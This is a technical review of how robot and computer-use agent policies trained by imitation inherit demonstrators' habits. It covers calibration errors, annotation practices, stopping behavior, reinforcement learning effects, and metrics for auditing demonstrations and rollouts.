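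The deployed robot sometimes has to wait too. Maniformer reports that every extra 100 milliseconds of gripper delay adds about 200 milliseconds to a pick-and-place, because the arm has to wait for the gripper once to close and once to open. The gripper is just as slow after training, so the policy should copy these pauses. Pauses the demonstrator made to wait for delayed video look similar in the log, but the policy doesn't need them. An engineer would have to measure the two delays separately to decide which pauses to remove.

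### What the operator's display leaves out

Yamaguchi and colleagues varied only the display, showing novices a robot hand either in its real shape or as points. The depth camera that supplied the policy's input recorded the real hand in every condition. The points left out most of the hand, so operators who used them saw less of it than the camera did but more of what was behind it.

The table gives the full results for the two kinds of policy, one using a scan of the scene and the other using points on the hand and the mug. Each figure is the share of attempts in which the policy put the mug in the box within 400 steps:

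| Operators' display | Policy with scan | Policy with points |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, real hand | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Novices, all points colored | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Novices, only thumb and index finger colored | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Experts, real hand | 62.0% | 70.0% |

The ranking of the three novice groups reverses when the policy senses points instead of the scan. With the thumb-and-index demonstrations, the point policy did better than the scan policy in all five training runs.

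One possible explanation is that operators who could see past the hand made movements that depended on what was behind it. The scan can't show that area, but the point policy receives the mug's estimated position. Two results weigh against this explanation. Operators who saw all the points colored could also see past the hand, but their demonstrations didn't benefit. The real-hand display also produced nearly as large a gain as the thumb-and-index display, even though operators using it couldn't see past the hand.

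The colored points also brightened when they came close to the mug, while the real hand gave no such signal. In a small test on a physical robot, scan policies trained on data from the four groups, in the order of the table, succeeded in 5, 6, 7 and 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts per policy are too few to show any difference. The study gives some reason to choose the operator's display and the policy's input together, but it doesn't establish which feature of the display matters.

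### Miscalibrated recordings

A demonstrator can act sensibly while the robot records the action wrongly. The robot measures each joint's angle from a *zero position*. If that position is off by 4 degrees, every reading from that joint is too.

The Maniformer team tested what this does to a policy. The left arm had to pick up a test tube and hand it to the right arm, which inserted it into a rack. The team took accurate recordings and added fixed errors to the joint readings in batches of 25 demonstrations. Each policy trained on 100 demonstrations and had 30 trials. The table gives its success at the precise part of the task, the handover and insertion:

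| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| All accurate | 63.3% |
| 25 accurate, 75 with errors in a consistent direction | 66.7% |
| None accurate, errors that cancel out on average | 20.0% |
| None accurate, errors in a consistent direction | 26.7% |

Each figure has a 95% margin of error of about 14 to 16 points. The policies with 66.7% and 26.7% success were each trained on 100 demonstrations and differed in only 25 of them. The interval for the 40-point gap between them runs from 15 to 59 points, so the 25 accurate demonstrations almost certainly helped.

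Whether the inaccurate 75 did any harm is less clear. The policy trained on them scored slightly higher than the one trained entirely on accurate data, but the interval for that difference runs from about −20 to 26 points, so a moderate loss is still possible.

The errors affected only what the policy sensed, not the movements it learned to make. The policy predicts changes in joint angles, and a constant error $b$ disappears when one reading is subtracted from the next:

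$$(q_{t+1} + b) - (q_t + b) = q_{t+1} - q_t$$

If the policy predicted target angles instead, the error could enter the actions as well. A robot that reads 4 degrees too high would record a true target of 30 degrees as 34. A policy that mainly used camera images would then have two conflicting targets for the same scene.

Errors in joint readings can mislead the policy even if they cancel out on average. Suppose the readings are 4 degrees too high in half the demonstrations and 4 degrees too low in the other half. At a reading of 30 degrees, the joint is at 26 degrees in the first half and 34 in the second. The average is correct, but no demonstration pairs that reading with a joint at 30 degrees, as it would be on a robot with accurate sensors. Adding demonstrations with accurate readings supplies these examples.

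The Maniformer team suggests that mixed errors teach the policy to rely more on its cameras and less on its joint readings. That may be why the inaccurate recordings seemed to hurt performance so little when a quarter of the data was accurate. But vision alone can't have been enough, or the policies trained without accurate data would also have worked. The handover needs precise coordination, and the policy probably used both its cameras and its joint readings.

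The accurate quarter of the data may have helped because it matched the test robot, not because it was accurate. To check this, the team could run the policy trained without accurate data on a robot whose joint errors match one of the training batches. If matching explains the benefit, the policy should do much better on that robot than it did on the accurate one.

Random errors are a different problem from a fixed error that lasts through a whole demonstration. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) corrupts individual states and actions with a set probability, such as 20% or 40%, mostly with errors that average zero. Because these errors vary from step to step, neighboring steps can help reveal the true values. Using a model to restore the recordings before training gave consistent gains with several kinds of noise, including biased noise. With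 a constant joint error, neighboring readings are all wrong by the same amount, so smoothing them doesn't help.

### When the deployed sensors are wrong

A policy trained on accurate recordings can still fail because of errors on the robot that runs it. Maniformer reports that all 30 trials failed when a policy ran on a robot with different joint calibration from the one used for recording, so the true success rate in that setup is probably below about 11%. Maniformer doesn't report whether training on mixed calibrations would have helped, though its idea about cameras suggests that it might.

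In this case the demonstrators' habits may have been good. A policy that has learned to close the gripper when the joints reach certain angles will close it in the wrong place if the angles are wrong, and recording smoother demonstrations wouldn't fix this. Similarly, Ehsani and colleagues' object-search policy improved by 30 percentage points when it was given the locations of visible targets from the simulator, with no change in how the demonstrators searched.

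Whether a policy can use its history to correct sensor errors depends on the kind of error and on how predictable the environment is. Song and colleagues analyze a model in which a sensor gives a misleading reading with a small probability $\delta$ at each step. If the environment is predictable, earlier readings help identify the true state, and the total loss from copying an expert stays on the order of $\delta$ however long the task lasts. If the environment changes randomly at every step, earlier readings are little help in identifying the current state, and the loss can grow in proportion to $\delta$ times the number of steps. For example, if 5% of readings are misleading, the policy gets about five of them in 100 steps and may take the wrong action each time.

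A constant calibration error is harder to average out, even in a predictable environment, because every reading from the same joint repeats it. The policy can detect the error only by comparing those readings with something else, such as its camera images.

### Whether some demonstrators suit poor sensors better

A literature search found no experiment that varies both the source of the demonstrations and the level of sensor noise. Any conclusion about how the two interact is therefore inferred from separate studies.

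Each of the closest experiments leaves something out. Song and colleagues compared five experts, but they varied the motor noise in the experts' training, not the sensor noise in the students' environment. Zisselman and colleagues used several noise levels, but only in the operators' video. The Maniformer team varied the errors in joint readings but used only one set of original demonstrations.

Together, these studies suggest that a planner with thin margins would become a worse teacher as the student's sensors got worse, because the student would be less able to tell when a narrow gap was safe. People who probe or search might remain better teachers, since their methods depend less on one accurate reading. But probing still requires some sensing, because a policy that can't tell whether the peg has gone in may keep probing after it has succeeded.

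A direct test would be to clone one policy from a planner's demonstrations and another from people's, then run both at several levels of sensor noise. Suppose that as the noise increased, the success rate of the policy trained on the planner fell from 80% to 40%, while that of the policy trained on people fell only from 70% to 60%. The planner's demonstrations would then be better for a robot with good sensors but worse for one with poor sensors. If both rates fell by 20 points, the planner's demonstrations would be better at either noise level.

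## Language agents trained on human trajectories

People who use computers also have habits that their tasks don't require. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes three people converting a spreadsheet file with a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. One pressed F12 to open the "Save As" window and finished in 42 actions. Another opened the File menu with a shortcut, pressed a letter key, and took 70. The third moved through the menu one item at a time and took 100.

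An agent cloned from the third person's recording could learn the slow route along with the task. If it behaved like the robot in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, which kept about 90% of the extra distance in its demonstrations, it would keep about 52 of the 58 extra actions. But most experiments on language agents measure only whether the agent finishes the task, so there is much less evidence about their habits than about robots' habits.

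### What a recording of computer use holds

Wang and colleagues used their recording tool to build AgentNet, a collection of 22,625 tasks that people carried out on desktop computers. The tasks average 18.6 steps. Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of human demonstrations on websites, has 2,350 tasks and averages 7.3 steps per task by the same researchers' count.

The people who recorded AgentNet contributed very unequal amounts. Before the final checks, 294 crowdworkers had supplied 1,218 tasks, about four each, while 44 people at two annotation companies had supplied 6,975, about 159 each. Cloning gives more weight to habits that appear in more examples, so if the tasks were equally long, those 44 people would influence the policy nearly six times as much as all the crowdworkers together.

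The annotators' instructions can also affect the data. Wang and colleagues asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. This encourages people to pick long tasks, and perhaps to use more steps than they need. By contrast, in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) gave their two annotators no instructions about length, and 68% of the 312 tasks they kept took ten steps or fewer.

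Habits also seem to vary with the operating system. In AgentNet, scrolling makes up 5.5% of actions on macOS, 4.5% on Windows and 2.1% on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Typing makes up 7.7%, 7.9% and 9.8%, respectively. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra scrolling on macOS to Apple's trackpads and the extra typing on Ubuntu to its users' preference for the keyboard. They also say that Windows users right-click more, but their figures are 1.1% for Windows and 2.4% for Ubuntu. The tasks and annotators weren't matched across systems, so the effect of the equipment can't be isolated from these figures.

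Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotators may not know the most efficient methods, such as shortcuts or short programs. Their software removes wandering cursor movements from the log, but it can't replace three menu selections with a shortcut.

In a screenshot taken just before a click, the cursor is already on the button. An agent could therefore learn to click wherever the cursor is, which is the same mistake as braking only when the dashboard light is on. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues go back to the start of the mouse movement and use the last clearly different screenshot before it.

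### Reasons written by another model

A recording shows what someone clicked but not why. When Wang and colleagues trained models on the recorded actions alone, success on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, was only 4.4%. They therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet add written reasoning in three roles:

- A reflector compares the screen before and after each action and marks actions that were wrong or redundant.
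- A generator writes the reasoning for each step, given the task, the earlier steps and the action that the person took.
- A summarizer rewrites the person's description of the goal and scores the whole demonstration.

Training skips the steps that the reflector marks as wrong or redundant, so the agent isn't trained to repeat the person's mistakes. The reasoning for later steps can still mention those mistakes and explain how to recover from them. In one comparison, the success rate on OSWorld was 15.3% with this detailed reasoning and 11.5% with a shorter style.

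The finished demonstration combines a person's actions with explanations written by another model, Claude. Because Claude is given the actions first, it can supply a sensible reason for something the person did out of habit. If someone opens a menu because they don't know the shortcut, Claude might explain that the menu is the logical place to look. The agent would then learn both the slow route and a justification for it.

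The reflector may remove some habits, but only those Claude identifies as redundant. A click that has no effect is easy to spot, but a slow method that works could pass as correct at every step.

### The same model, different demonstrators

He et al. trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a language model that also takes images, on human and machine-made demonstrations. They began with 312 human recordings, which two annotators completed in a single day, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a thought for every action. They then tried several ways of adding Claude's own behavior.

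In the most successful version, Claude looked at the screen at each step of a human recording and proposed nine other actions, with a thought for each. Nobody carried these actions out. The researchers also had Claude attempt the 312 tasks itself, ten times each. They tested the resulting agents on 141 Windows tasks with a limit of 30 steps:

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.9% |
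| 312 human recordings | 17.2% |
| 3,120 runs by Claude | 26.2% |
| 312 human recordings and 2,808 runs by Claude | 26.9% |
| 312 human recordings, with nine of Claude's alternatives at each step | 36.0% |

The human recordings raised success by only about three tasks. The agent trained on Claude's demonstrations scored 9 points higher than the one trained on people's, but it had ten times as many demonstrations, so the gap doesn't establish that Claude is the better demonstrator. Treating the results as independent samples gives an interval of about −1 to 19 points for the gap. Claude also wrote the thoughts in both datasets, so neither agent learned from people alone.

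The agent trained on human recordings plus Claude's alternative actions did clearly better than the one trained on the recordings alone. At each step it trained on one human action and nine of Claude's, so an agent that copied this data perfectly would act mostly like Claude. The human demonstrators probably contributed mainly the situations they reached. Each recording leads to a finished task, so Claude could suggest actions along a successful route without being led off it by its own earlier mistakes. He et al. give a similar explanation.

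They report success but not how many steps each version took, or how often it repeated an action or backtracked. The experiment therefore can't give a retention ratio.

Some later systems use machine-made demonstrations. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes web agents trained on runs by a system based on GPT-5.4. It reports the average number of steps for agents of different sizes, but these averages don't show how a different demonstrator would change the number. For *ANCHOR* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the work to produce 1,777 successful desktop demonstrations. They average 17.2 steps, compared with 7.7 and 5.6 in two earlier machine-made collections. The earlier collections cover websites and phones, so the tasks may explain much of the difference. AgentNet's human demonstrations are about as long as ANCHOR's machine-made ones, so length alone doesn't reliably distinguish human demonstrations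 from machine-made ones.

### Knowing when to stop

Ending a task is one of the clearest habits to test, because an agent has to choose a specific action to end it. That action makes up only about 4–6% of the recorded actions in AgentNet.

Wang and colleagues tested agents on 100 human recordings that they had kept out of training. At each step, the agent had to choose an action that the researchers accepted as correct, and it had to end the task at exactly the right point. The agents trained on AgentNet chose more acceptable actions overall than OpenAI's computer-use agent but were worse at stopping:

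| Agent | All actions correct | Stopped correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 48.0% | 3.1% |
| Same size, trained on AgentNet | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, before training | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| Same size, trained on AgentNet | 79.1% | 55.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 80.0% |

Training on the recordings made the models better at stopping when a task was finished, especially the smaller one. But an agent can match people's clicks closely and still be worse at recognizing a finished task than an agent that never trained on those recordings.

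He et al. found a related problem when they let their agent take more steps. Its success rate rose from 26.9% with a limit of 15 steps to 36.0% with 30, then fell to 31.4% with 50. The agent often kept going after finishing the task and undid its own work. They blame the training data, in which over 90% of the human recordings were short. However, the original model's success rate also fell, from 14.9% at 30 steps to 11.9% at 50. Its relative drop was 20%, compared with 13% for the trained agent, so the short demonstrations probably weren't the main cause.

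Their results on impossible tasks are better evidence of a copied habit. OSWorld contains 30 tasks that can't be done, and an agent passes one by declaring failure at any point. The original model passed 86.7% of them and the trained agent 63.3%, although the trained agent did better on tasks that could be done. He and colleagues use this to criticize the scoring, since a weak model can pass by giving up. But it also suggests that training made the agent less likely to give up. The annotators could discard recordings they weren't happy with, or rewrite a task to match what they had done, so the human data probably contained few examples of giving up. The tested agent was trained on both people's and Claude's actions, so the results don't show which source changed its behavior.

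The number of examples of stopping also matters when the demonstrator is a model. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports lessons from over a thousand training experiments on computer-use agents. The agent stopped too early when trained on too many examples of successful endings, and didn't stop when trained on too few. The paper doesn't give the rates, but the mixture formula predicts this pattern if finished and nearly finished tasks look alike to the agent.

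The agents learned to declare failure much more quickly than to recognize success. One reason may be that, for impossible tasks, the researchers removed from the data every action before the final declaration of failure, so the agents never saw anyone attempt such a task before giving up.

### Clicking again and again

A model's successful runs can contain unnecessary steps. Xue and colleagues use another model to find these steps and leave them out of training. They report that without this filtering, agents sometimes click the same point endlessly or choose conflicting actions on the same screen. This resembles how robots trained by behavior cloning turn short pauses into long ones.

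Agents can also repeat actions for reasons other than copying the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues describe agents that repeat a wrong action when it has no visible effect. Because the screen hasn't changed, the agent sees almost the same input and tends to make the same choice. To distinguish this from copying, a researcher would have to vary the number of repeated clicks in the training data.

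Allowing more steps does little for an agent that is stuck. Raising the limit from 50 steps to 100 increased the success rate of Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter agent only from 34.1% to 34.8%. At the higher limit, successful runs averaged 11.6 steps and failed runs averaged 30.6. An average over all runs would therefore make an agent that fails more often look slower than another, even if both worked the same way on the tasks they finished.

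### How agents differ from people

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared eight sighted and eight blind people with agents on the same 30 tasks. One agent used the mouse and keyboard, and another used a screen reader. The researchers labeled each recording at several levels, from individual key presses to methods such as opening or editing a file, and scored how similar the recurring patterns were.

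For individual actions, the mouse-and-keyboard agent scored 42.8 for similarity to sighted people, who scored 86.2 for similarity to one another. The agent double-clicked about twice as often as they did and never dragged anything. It also typed more without a break, such as entering a long web address where a person would click through a site. But for methods, its similarity to sighted people was 73.5, close to the 76.8 among sighted people.

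The result looks a little like the detour experiment, in which the robot kept the overall route and smoothed out some of the fine motion. But the researchers didn't vary the agents' training, so the shared methods may not come from copying. The task itself can require the same steps, such as opening a document before editing it.

The comparison also shows how much behavior depends on the interface. The screen-reader agent needed 3.0 times as many actions as the mouse-and-keyboard agent, and blind participants needed 2.9 times as many as sighted ones. A long run can therefore reflect the agent's current tools rather than its demonstrators' habits.

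Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues report that agents left out some of the corrections, requests for help and tidying up that people included. Sighted people pursued 86 distinct goals across the 30 tasks, while the mouse-and-keyboard agent pursued 45. But eight people supplied 240 recordings and the agent only 30, so people would probably have shown more variety even if each person had behaved like the agent. The agent also checked its work more often than sighted people did, so it wasn't simply less careful.

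### Habits in written text

Researchers can also test whether models copy style in text, where they can count words and measure length exactly. However, these language agents learn from little human prose, because Claude wrote the reasoning in both AgentNet and He and colleagues' data.

He and colleagues trained an agent on actions from both people and Claude, with Claude's thoughts for both. After training, the agent wrote noticeably longer thoughts and checked and corrected itself more. They observed this in a sample of runs but didn't measure the length of the thoughts or compare the agent with the one trained only on human recordings. The change is consistent with the agent copying Claude's style.

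Xue and colleagues measured a change in the opposite direction. They took a model that reasons at length before answering and trained it on computer use mixed with general questions and answers that didn't contain long reasoning. Afterwards, the average length of the model's responses on general tests fell 31%, from 3,620 tokens (short pieces of text) to 2,514, and their style changed too. The model's score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, fell from 78.1% to 68.1%.

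The researchers attribute the drop in scores mainly to the mismatch between the general data and the model's earlier training. When they trained a model that had already learned from similar data, its MMMU score barely changed. A style in the training data can therefore affect a model's answers well beyond the tasks the engineers care about. But the researchers don't report the length of the training answers and also changed other parts of the training at the same time, so the 31% isn't a retention ratio.

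Engineers also use demonstrations to deliberately change how a model writes. Wang and colleagues first trained their largest agent on a wide range of detailed reasoning. They later added 8,000 runs by a system built around OpenAI's o3 model, with reasoning in a shorter, denser format that they wanted the agent to adopt.

Chat models are harder to interpret because most learn from preference ratings as well as by copying demonstrations. People who write demonstrations supply the words themselves, but raters only choose between answers that a model wrote, so they can make a word more common without ever using it.

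Suppose the people who write demonstrations use a certain word in 1% of their answers and the finished model uses it in 5%. A perfect copy would use it in 1%, so something else must explain the rest. By the odds formula, a small preference is enough. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the share from 1% to 5% takes a reward advantage of

$$0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.01/0.99} \approx 0.17$$

A model's favorite word could also come from its earlier training on other text. Or contributors may have secretly used a chatbot, which would bring that chatbot's style into data labeled as human. To trace the word to human contributors, a researcher would need text that people definitely wrote themselves and copies of the model from before and after the preference training. A program that could reliably identify a model from its prose would show that the model had a style but not where the style came from.

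### What reinforcement learning changes

In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tracked a set of habits through imitation and then reinforcement learning. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to direct a simulated robot that arranges blocks on a table. The model views the scene, writes out its reasoning and outputs a short instruction, such as to push one block toward another. A separate policy, kept fixed throughout, moves the arm. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, provided the demonstrations.

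After imitation, each model used the different types of instruction in proportions close to Gemini's. Reinforcement learning then changed these proportions only in places, mainly where the model still differed from Gemini. Reinforcement learning without imitation also improved success, but the model often settled on different proportions and overused certain instructions.

The reward was higher for instructions with the same intent as Gemini's. This alone could keep the mix close to Gemini's, so the result doesn't show that Gemini's habits would persist under a reward for finished tasks. But the models trained without imitation had the same kind of reward and ended up with a different mix, so the starting point had a lasting effect, as it did in *PIRLNav*. Here the effect was visible in the model's choices as well as its success rate.

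Reinforcement learning did nearly eliminate some habits, such as the model's rarely used instructions to separate two blocks or touch one. Like *PIRLNav*, the method did not penalize moving away from the cloned policy, so nothing kept the model from dropping rare choices that earned less reward.

Agreement with the demonstrator can also lower a model's success rate. In one test, the task was to make a diagonal line of blocks, which was not in the training. The success rate was 34.6% for the original model, 37.8% after imitation, and 30.9% after reinforcement learning, close to Gemini's own 29.9%. Wu and colleagues say that Gemini and the original model preferred different instructions for this task. The reward seems to have moved the model toward Gemini's less successful approach.

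Reinforcement learning can exaggerate a habit too. Gemini often repeated an instruction, for example when a block needed several pushes. In early experiments, the model learned to repeat its previous instruction because this often matched Gemini's next one, an instance of the copycat problem. The researchers removed repeated steps from the reinforcement learning data. The finished model repeated instructions almost as often as it had before reinforcement learning, so removing those steps didn't stop it from repeating instructions where that was useful.

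Xue and colleagues used preference pairs to target specific habits in computer-use agents. A program finds the step at which a failed run first departs from a successful one, and training then favors the better action over the mistake. At the next step, training favors stopping to reflect over carrying on blindly. This stage raised success by about three percentage points for each of two models, but they don't report how often the agents carried on blindly before and after. The method compares each choice with a fixed earlier copy of the agent, so by the odds formula, a habit that appears equally in the preferred and rejected examples should stay about as common as before.

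They also found that a lot of imitation at the start gave good scores on the demonstrations but made the agent harder to improve later. About 1,000 demonstrations were enough to begin with. They give no figures for the larger amount, but the result fits the theory that reinforcement learning is slow to change habits an agent almost always shows.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to an agent trained on AgentNet. Their method compares a run's result with the average of a group of runs, then divides the difference by the number of steps. If the difference is 1, each step gets 0.1 in a 10-step run but only 0.025 in a 40-step run. The method thus encourages each step more strongly in short successes than in long ones. It also discourages each step less in long failures than in short ones, which the researchers hope will make the agent explore longer when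 it is stuck. However, this could also reduce the penalty for each step when an agent fails by clicking the same button 40 times. Rewards rose faster than with a standard method, but the researchers don't report step counts or repeated actions, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to habits learned from people.

### How far the robot findings carry over

The experiments show that changing the demonstrations can change when a language agent stops, how it phrases its reasoning and which instructions it chooses. In most of the clearest examples, the demonstrator was another model. None of the experiments counted how often a human habit, such as using menus instead of shortcuts, appeared in the recordings and then in the trained agent's behavior. The idea that an agent would keep most of a person's slow route therefore still rests on an analogy with robots. That analogy is weaker for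 coding agents, because the evidence here comes from web browsing, desktop use and instructions to robots.

A language model's extensive earlier training should weaken some habits, because the model has usually read about several ways to do a task, while a robot policy may have seen only one. When asked to reopen a closed browser tab, one of Wang and colleagues' agents sometimes used a one-step shortcut and sometimes went through the history menu. Reinforcement learning can favor the shortcut because the agent already tries it.

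Memory could make habits appear together in language agents, as it can in robots. Wang and colleagues' agents receive a written list of their earlier actions along with recent screenshots, so an agent that has just used two menus might keep using menus instead of shortcuts.

Mixing data sources dilutes any one person's habits, but it can make a habit's origin harder to trace. Xue and colleagues began training their agent on machine-made demonstrations, some of which came from Wang and colleagues' agents, which had learned from people. A human habit could therefore reach a second agent through data that contains no human recordings.

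Habits can also affect an agent's actions through its written reasoning. When Wu and colleagues asked their model to arrange blocks in a V shape, it succeeded 69.2% of the time with its full reasoning, 26.6% when they cut the reasoning off after 50 tokens and 20.3% with none. When the task was to clear blocks from half of the table, removing the reasoning made almost no difference. On tasks where the reasoning matters, an agent that copies another model's way of reasoning may also copy some of its decisions, even if a person supplied the original clicks.

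## How to audit for inherited habits

To find out whether a policy has inherited a habit, an auditor measures the habit in the demonstrations, looks for it in the policy's rollouts, and then changes the demonstrations to see whether the policy changes too. This is much easier if the team prepares before training. An auditor can't compare two operators afterwards unless the team logged who recorded each demonstration.

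### Logging the source

Each demonstration's metadata should include the operator, the interface, the robot's calibration and the version of the recording software, because any of these can produce a pattern that looks like a habit. A calibration error can make an operator appear to hold the arm at a slightly different angle. A software update that trims idle time from the start of recordings makes an operator seem to have stopped hesitating. The metadata should also include the date, since operators speed up over their first weeks.

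An auditor can't separate causes that always occur together, even with a complete log. If one operator always uses a joystick and another always uses a leader arm, their recordings will differ, but the auditor can't tell whether the person or the device is responsible. A remedy that takes little effort is to rotate operators between interfaces and workstations for a small share of the recordings.

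### Measuring the demonstrations

The auditor then measures path length, duration, pauses and reversals of direction for each source. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, describe a system that runs similar checks automatically after each recording on a humanoid robot. It measures stalling as the share of steps with almost no commanded movement:

$$f_{\text{static}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\lVert a_t\rVert < \theta\}$$

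Here $a_t$ is the command at step $t$, $N$ is the number of steps, and the bracket equals 1 if the command is smaller than the threshold $\theta$. The system also measures how often the gripper command switches between open and closed, and how much of the time the commands are near their limits.

The system sets the threshold $\theta$ from the commands in each recording. This may work for giving one person feedback, but it could hide differences between operators, because a slow operator gets a lower threshold. An audit that compares operators needs one fixed threshold.

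For smoothness, the system uses a version of jerk that has no units:

$$\text{LDLJ} = \log\left(\frac{T^3}{v_{\max}^2}\int_0^{T}\lVert \dddot{x}(t)\rVert^2\,dt\right)$$

$T$ is the duration in seconds, $v_{\max}$ is the top speed and $x(t)$ is the position of the joints. If a robot repeats the same movement at half speed, this score stays the same, while average jerk falls to an eighth. But a pause raises the score even if the rest of the movement is smooth. A pause as long as the movement doubles $T$ and adds $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ to the score. It is therefore best to count pauses separately and cut them out before measuring smoothness.

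Experts had judged 28 of 100 test recordings to be failures. The system flagged 26 recordings, 24 of them correctly. It missed four failures, mostly where something blocked the camera or the lack of progress was subtle. It can also find problems that are hard to see in a video, such as a successful handover in which both arms had stretched almost to their joint limits.

Narayanan and colleagues also turned these checks into written advice for operators. On a handover task, a novice who received advice after every attempt succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts, while two novices without advice on that task succeeded in 67% and 53%. With only three people, individual talent could explain the whole difference. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if it had at most three errors, so the success measure was close to what the advice taught. They didn't train a policy on any of the recordings.

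### Why a good detector can be a bad filter

Teams often use quality scores to decide which demonstrations to delete. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, objects that researchers validate these scores by checking how well they detect bad demonstrations, not by testing the policy trained on the remaining demonstrations.

The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen good demonstration above a randomly chosen bad one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank bad demonstrations above good ones.

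Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, tested seven scores for filtering simulated demonstrations, in many of which the gripper opened too early. Filtering with the score that best detected these errors (AUROC 0.804) produced a policy that succeeded in only 13.3% of runs, while filtering with a weaker detector (0.638) produced one that succeeded in 90.0%. Without filtering, the policy succeeded in 3.3%.

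The sizes of these gaps may not carry over to other datasets. Of the 80 demonstrations, 64 were defective, and each filter kept 60, so even a perfect filter would have kept 44 defective ones. Filtering with a score that tended to rank defective demonstrations higher (0.280) still led to 77.8% success, so the policy's success must have depended on more than the number of defective demonstrations that remained.

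More generally, many scores mainly measure duration. The defective demonstrations ran for 500 steps and the good ones for about 325. Five of the seven scores separated them perfectly until Bedi cut every demonstration to the same length. One of the five then fell to 0.440, slightly worse than guessing.

The same thing happens with real operators. In the robomimic recordings of people moving a can, Bassi (2026), *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, found that a published smoothness score, spectral arc length, distinguished "better" operators from "worse" ones with an AUROC of 0.952, but duration alone reached 0.957. Among demonstrations of similar length, the AUROC for spectral arc length fell to 0.628, while the AUROC for average jerk rose from 0.584 to 0.896. Only seven demonstrations in that comparison came from the "worse" operators, but Bassi found the same reversal on the nut task.

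Filtering demonstrations by a score can do more harm than deleting them at random. Bassi tried another published score, which measures how far a movement differs from a smoothed copy of itself, on machine-made demonstrations that included failures. A policy trained on the best-scoring half succeeded in 24.0% of runs, compared with 36.0% for a random half. Example recordings suggest that the score favored failures because a failing arm hovers and barely moves, which a smooth curve fits well, while a successful grasp requires a large, decisive movement.

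The type of policy matters as well. Keeping the demonstrations with the lowest jerk made no clear difference to one type (33.2% success, against 36.0% for a random half) but nearly doubled a diffusion policy's success rate, from 11.6% to 21.2%.

Some errors are harder to filter out than others. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compared small disturbances, such as tremor, with a wrong action at a decisive moment. Scores based only on the commands could find the disturbances but not the wrong action. Scores that also used the arm's position found the wrong action, but filtering with even the best of them recovered only about a third of the lost success. Bedi also points out that averaging over many demonstrations removes only the disturbances. Most inherited habits are probably more like the wrong action, so an auditor should record where the arm went as well as how it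 moved.

It helps to identify the phase of a task where a habit occurs, but not to combine the scores for all the phases into one. Bedi tried combining them on three tasks, and it was never the best of three filtering methods. Three of the four phases contained no defect, so their scores diluted the score of the phase that did.

### Checking that the observations explain the choices

Before training, the auditor should also check whether the policy's observations will include the reasons for the demonstrator's choices. One way is to list the main decisions in the task, such as which arm to use, and train a small model to predict each decision from what the policy would have observed up to that point. The auditor should then test the model on demonstrations it wasn't trained on.

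Suppose operators use each arm half the time and the model predicts the arm correctly in 52% of cases. Either the operators knew something that isn't in the recording, or they chose arbitrarily. The auditor can test this by giving the model the suspected missing information, such as the block's true position. If its accuracy jumps to 95%, the operators were acting on that information. The team can then add a sensor or have operators search through the robot's own view first, as in the Maniformer experiment.

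### Comparing rollouts with demonstrations

After training, the auditor takes the same measurements from the rollouts, using the same code and starting positions. With policies trained on two different sources, the auditor can then calculate a retention ratio for each habit. Calculating this ratio both for all runs and for successful runs alone is useful because a stuck robot can look like one that has learned to pause.

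Counts like these only find habits that someone thought to count. Trajectory distances can reveal other differences. *Dynamic time warping* (DTW) matches the points of two trajectories in order, letting one point match several, and finds the matching with the smallest total distance. The calculation builds up from the start of both trajectories:

$$D(i,j) = |a_i - b_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

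$D(i,j)$ is the smallest total for the first $i$ points of one trajectory and the first $j$ of the other. The *Wasserstein distance* ignores the order of the points. It treats each trajectory as a pile of sand spread over the places visited, and measures how much sand has to move to turn one pile into the other, multiplied by how far it moves.

For example, compare a gripper that moves straight through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 with three others:

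| Trajectory | Positions | DTW | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pause | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| With an overshoot | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| In reverse | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 8 | 0 |

DTW doesn't detect the pause, because the 1 in the straight trajectory can match all three 1s without adding any distance. Adding the gripper's speed to each point would fix this. The Wasserstein distance detects the pause but is zero between the original trajectory and its reverse.

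Raw distances are hard to interpret, so Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, rescale them:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{agent}} - d_{\text{human}}}{d_{\text{random}} - d_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{agent}}$ is the distance between the agent's runs and people's, $d_{\text{human}}$ is the distance between different people's runs, and $d_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between a random agent's runs and people's. If these are 6, 4 and 14, the similarity is 0.8.

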